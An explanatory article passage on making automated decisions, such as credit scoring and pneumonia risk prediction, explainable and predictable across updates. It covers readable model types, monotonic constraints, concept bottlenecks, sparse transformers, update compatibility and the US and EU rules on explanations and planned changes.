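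Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended list of dates, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the rules for the group of systems that includes credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027.

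These dates alone do not settle whether Article 86 applies to credit scoring before December 2027. The postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that the article has nothing to apply to until then. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems on a list in the Act, that credit scoring is on the list, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

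In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. Such a reason gives less information than even the loosest of the loan officer's rules, which includes the direction of each effect.

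The principal reason can also differ from the nearest change. The commentary lets lenders choose reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. In the Shapley example, the refused applicant lost slightly more points relative to the average for her missed payment than for her income. Her missed payment is therefore the principal reason, although the nearest change that would have got her the loan was to her income. The lender could comply by listing missed payments and income, in that order, without telling her that an income of 37.5 would have been enough.

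## Designing and updating decision systems so that changes can be anticipated

A lender that expects to have to explain its decisions can choose a model that lets people read off answers to many what-if questions. This choice limits the kinds of model the lender can use, and it helps only until the next update unless the lender controls what an update may change.

### Questions that people can answer by inspection

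The lender's formula is a sparse linear model, which has few terms and gives each input a fixed weight. A decision tree reaches a decision through a series of tests, such as whether the applicant has missed more than one payment and then whether their income is at least 37.5. An additive model adds up one contribution per input, as a linear formula does, but each contribution can follow any curve, so an extra thousand of income might help a lot at 20 and not at all at 200.

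| Question | Sparse linear model | Decision tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if one input were different? | Multiply the change by the weight | Follow the new path | Compare two points on the input's curve |
| Does the same change affect everyone's score equally? | Yes | No, it depends on the other answers | Yes, for people who start from the same value of that input |
| Whom does an edit to one part affect? | Everyone for whom that input isn't zero | Only people who reach that question | Only people on the edited stretch of the curve |
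| What if the training data were different? | Refit to find out | Refit to find out | Refit to find out |

In a decision tree that rejects everyone with more than one missed payment, an applicant with two can see that no income would have been enough. She can also ignore every input that the tree did not test on the way to her decision. But a tree can change a lot when developers refit it, because slightly different records may produce a different first test, and all the later tests depend on that one.

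### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method, which learned readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

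Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often in the data than those without it because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because the model predicted a low risk would have put them in serious danger.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by training without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, and the networks would recommend sending them home too. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, even though it was less accurate.

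Anyone with the network could have checked what it would predict for a patient if she did not have asthma, but the hard part was thinking to check. A readable model shows the answer even to people who haven't thought of the question. They still have to notice it, though, and the people who saw a formula for apartment prices did not catch more of its mistakes than those who didn't see it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of these patients:

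log-odds of death = b + (sum of one curve per input) + (sum of one surface per chosen pair of inputs)

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. The model had 46 inputs and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could view all of it in 56 graphs. The curve for age is at 0 for a 70-year-old patient and at 0.35 for an 86-year-old. Ignoring the pairs, being 86 rather than 70 would raise a risk of 10% to about 13.6%, and a risk of 50% to about 59%. The change in probability depends on the rest of the patient's record, even though the same 0.35 is added to everyone's log-odds.

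The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

A doctor can repair such a model by hand, either by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Refitting the model without the asthma input would be less predictable, because related inputs such as wheezing might take over part of its effect. Redrawing the term requires medical judgement, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The repaired model may look slightly worse when tested on old records, because asthma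 patients did better in those records.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but a hospital may change that care because of the prediction.

Readable graphs can still mislead. The heart-rate curve runs smoothly from 40 to 120, but the records contain no rates in that range because rates considered normal were entered as 0. The curve correctly shows what the model would output for a rate of 80, but no recorded outcome at that rate supports it. The graphs also describe correlations, so they don't show what would happen to a patient whose condition changed.

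The additive model lost little or no accuracy by being readable. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. It was 0.858 for the additive model, 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so they were probably at most slightly more accurate than the additive model.

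An additive model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days also matched the best alternative, but it had more than 4,000 terms, and nobody can study that many graphs. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the terms that contributed most to each patient's risk, often fewer than a hundred. This explains a single prediction well, but a pattern like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the thousands of other terms.

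### Making an output move in one direction

In the pneumonia model, predicted risk drops after age 100, probably because the data include very few patients that old. Caruana repaired this by requiring that predicted risk never fall as age rises. Such a requirement is called a monotonic constraint: as an input increases, the output can move in only one direction, if at all. In a linear formula, developers impose it by fixing the sign of that input's weight. In a neural network, they can allow only positive weights on every route from the input to the output, provided that each unit's output never falls when its total input rises.

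The constraint guarantees the answer to one type of what-if question for every possible input, even untested ones, whereas most of the tests of understanding described so far give only averages. Suppose the lender guarantees that a higher income never lowers anyone's score. The dishonest programmer's rule about incomes of 31.4159 would then be impossible unless the lender also approved everyone who earned more and was otherwise the same. But the guarantee has to cover the whole system, because a constraint on the model alone wouldn't prevent the programmer from adding the rule to the software around it.

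Monotonicity also makes advice safer to follow. An applicant who raises her income by more than she needed for approval will still be approved, as long as the model and her other inputs, such as her years in her current job, stay the same.

A constraint gives only the direction of an effect, and developers have to know the right direction. Some inputs have no single right direction. In the pneumonia data, the risk was higher for patients with a very high temperature and somewhat higher for those with a low one. A model whose predicted risk could only rise with temperature would misjudge the risk for patients with a low temperature.

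### Letting users correct a concept

Inputs such as photographs lack readable features, since a single pixel means little on its own. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split the model into two parts. The first turns the image into a few concepts that people named in advance, and the second computes the decision from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and the decision was a grade of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can correct that concept and see how the grade changes.

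The lender could use such a model to read the refused applicant's bank statements. A network would pass her income and one missed payment to the lender's formula. If a loan officer found that the missed payment was the bank's error, the officer could set the number of missed payments to zero, and the applicant would get the loan. This is an intervention on an internal part of the model, and the officer can work out its effect in advance because the formula after the bottleneck is short.

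Koh and colleagues reported that their network's accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and that it improved significantly when they replaced mistaken concepts with correct ones. Later work showed that the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. If the network reports 0.98 missed payments for people from one district and 1.02 for people from another, the number also carries information about where they live. Researchers call this leakage, which is a different problem from explanations that give away the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that training can produce leakage unintentionally. An officer who corrects 0.98 to 1 then removes information that the decision relied on, and the decision may change in a way she didn't expect.

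Developers can prevent much of this by allowing only whole numbers or yes-or-no answers through the bottleneck. The model then loses accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something important. People also have to label the concepts in the training data, which can be expensive. Correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even if the same smudge on the X-ray made several of them wrong.

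### Language models with few connections

Nobody can list in advance all the concepts a language model needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to make the whole network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

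They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

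A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. One opening bracket in eight tokens gives an average of 0.125, and two give 0.25, so the model gets both right. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted two mistakes:

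- An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets. With my numbers for the cut-off, two brackets in nine tokens give 0.22.
- A very long nested list should dilute the average. Two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close the list with one.

Both mistakes occurred in the complete model as well as in the isolated circuit, and the second also occurred in dense models of similar ability. This comes close to meeting the counterfactual criterion, since the researchers used the mechanism to predict how the model would fail on inputs they had not yet tried. But each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day's work, and they deliberately chose tasks that looked simple.

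Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding more weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

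Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a string's quotation mark from double to single and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

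Later work has changed the benefits of sparsity more than its drawbacks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But if Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary networks are already understandable, there is less reason to accept the drawbacks of sparsity. An alternative is to train models to explain themselves, though people would then depend on explanations that may be wrong.

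### Updates that break expectations

People who work with a model learn where it fails. Suppose the lender's old model decides 80 of 100 test cases correctly, and all 20 mistakes concern self-employed applicants. A loan officer has learned to check those applicants herself, and she catches every mistake. A new model gets 85 cases right. It corrects 11 of the old mistakes but makes six new ones, all about applicants with employers, whom the officer doesn't check. The new model is more accurate, but the lender now makes six wrong decisions on these cases instead of none.

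The share of cases that were right before and are wrong after an update is the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Here it is 6/100, or 6%. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, uses a closely related measure:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

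This is 74/80, or 92.5%. The two accuracies alone don't determine either number, because with 80 and 85 correct cases there could be anywhere from 0 to 15 new mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make a model more accurate and the people who use it less so. They also found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three tasks, which concerned reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Their remedy was to train the new model to minimise

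ordinary error + λ × (error on the examples the old model got right)

A higher λ penalizes new mistakes more heavily, so the new model keeps more of the old one's correct answers. It also leaves the new model less freedom to correct the old one's mistakes, and accuracy eventually falls. The lender has to balance accuracy against avoiding new mistakes. If its officers rely heavily on what they know about the old model, it might reasonably accept 83 correct cases with one new mistake rather than 85 with six.

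Neither measure quite captures the counterfactual criterion. An officer who predicts the new model's decisions from her knowledge of the old one will be wrong about both the six new mistakes and the 11 corrections. Her predictions fail in 17 cases out of 100, although only six of those are bad for the applicants.

A readable model makes it easier to tell people what has changed. After a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the hospital can announce that, on the log-odds scale, predictions have risen by a known amount for patients with asthma and shifted by a small constant for everyone else. With a retrained neural network, the hospital would have to compare the two versions on many patients, and it could still miss an important group.

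### Changes planned in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device in the United States normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a plan the agency has authorised. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for a device that uses AI should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects on safety and performance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance covers labelling and when a change still needs a new application.

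The August 2025 guidance replaced the FDA's December 2024 version, which used the same three parts and illustrated them with an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the monitor on more data to reduce false alarms, and states in advance how much sensitivity (the share of real emergencies detected) the monitor may lose. If the retrained monitor gives significantly fewer false alarms and stays within that limit, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

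In a second scenario, retraining doesn't change the monitor's false alarms or sensitivity, but the monitor can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this new ability without a new application, because the plan did not include it or a way to test it. The FDA also recommended limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

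These plans require only a prediction about overall performance, which is much less than the counterfactual criterion requires. The manufacturer can meet its targets by retraining until a version passes, without knowing why that version works. The targets also don't limit negative flips. Suppose that, out of 1,000 emergencies, the old monitor detected 900 and the new one detects 890, which is within an allowed margin of five percentage points. The new monitor misses 110 emergencies, and the old one would have caught between 10 and 110 of them.

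The 2024 version did include questions for manufacturers about this problem: whether they would rerun the updated model on earlier patients' data, whether they would tell users if the results differed in clinically important ways, and whether they had a plan for returning devices to the previous version. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to introduce predetermined change control plans themselves.

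The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. A provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

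A company that supplies credit-scoring software could therefore state at the outset that it will refit the model every year, and specify which weights may change, by how much, and how it will test the result. Unlike the monitor's manufacturer, it would not need a regulator to approve the plan first, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves.
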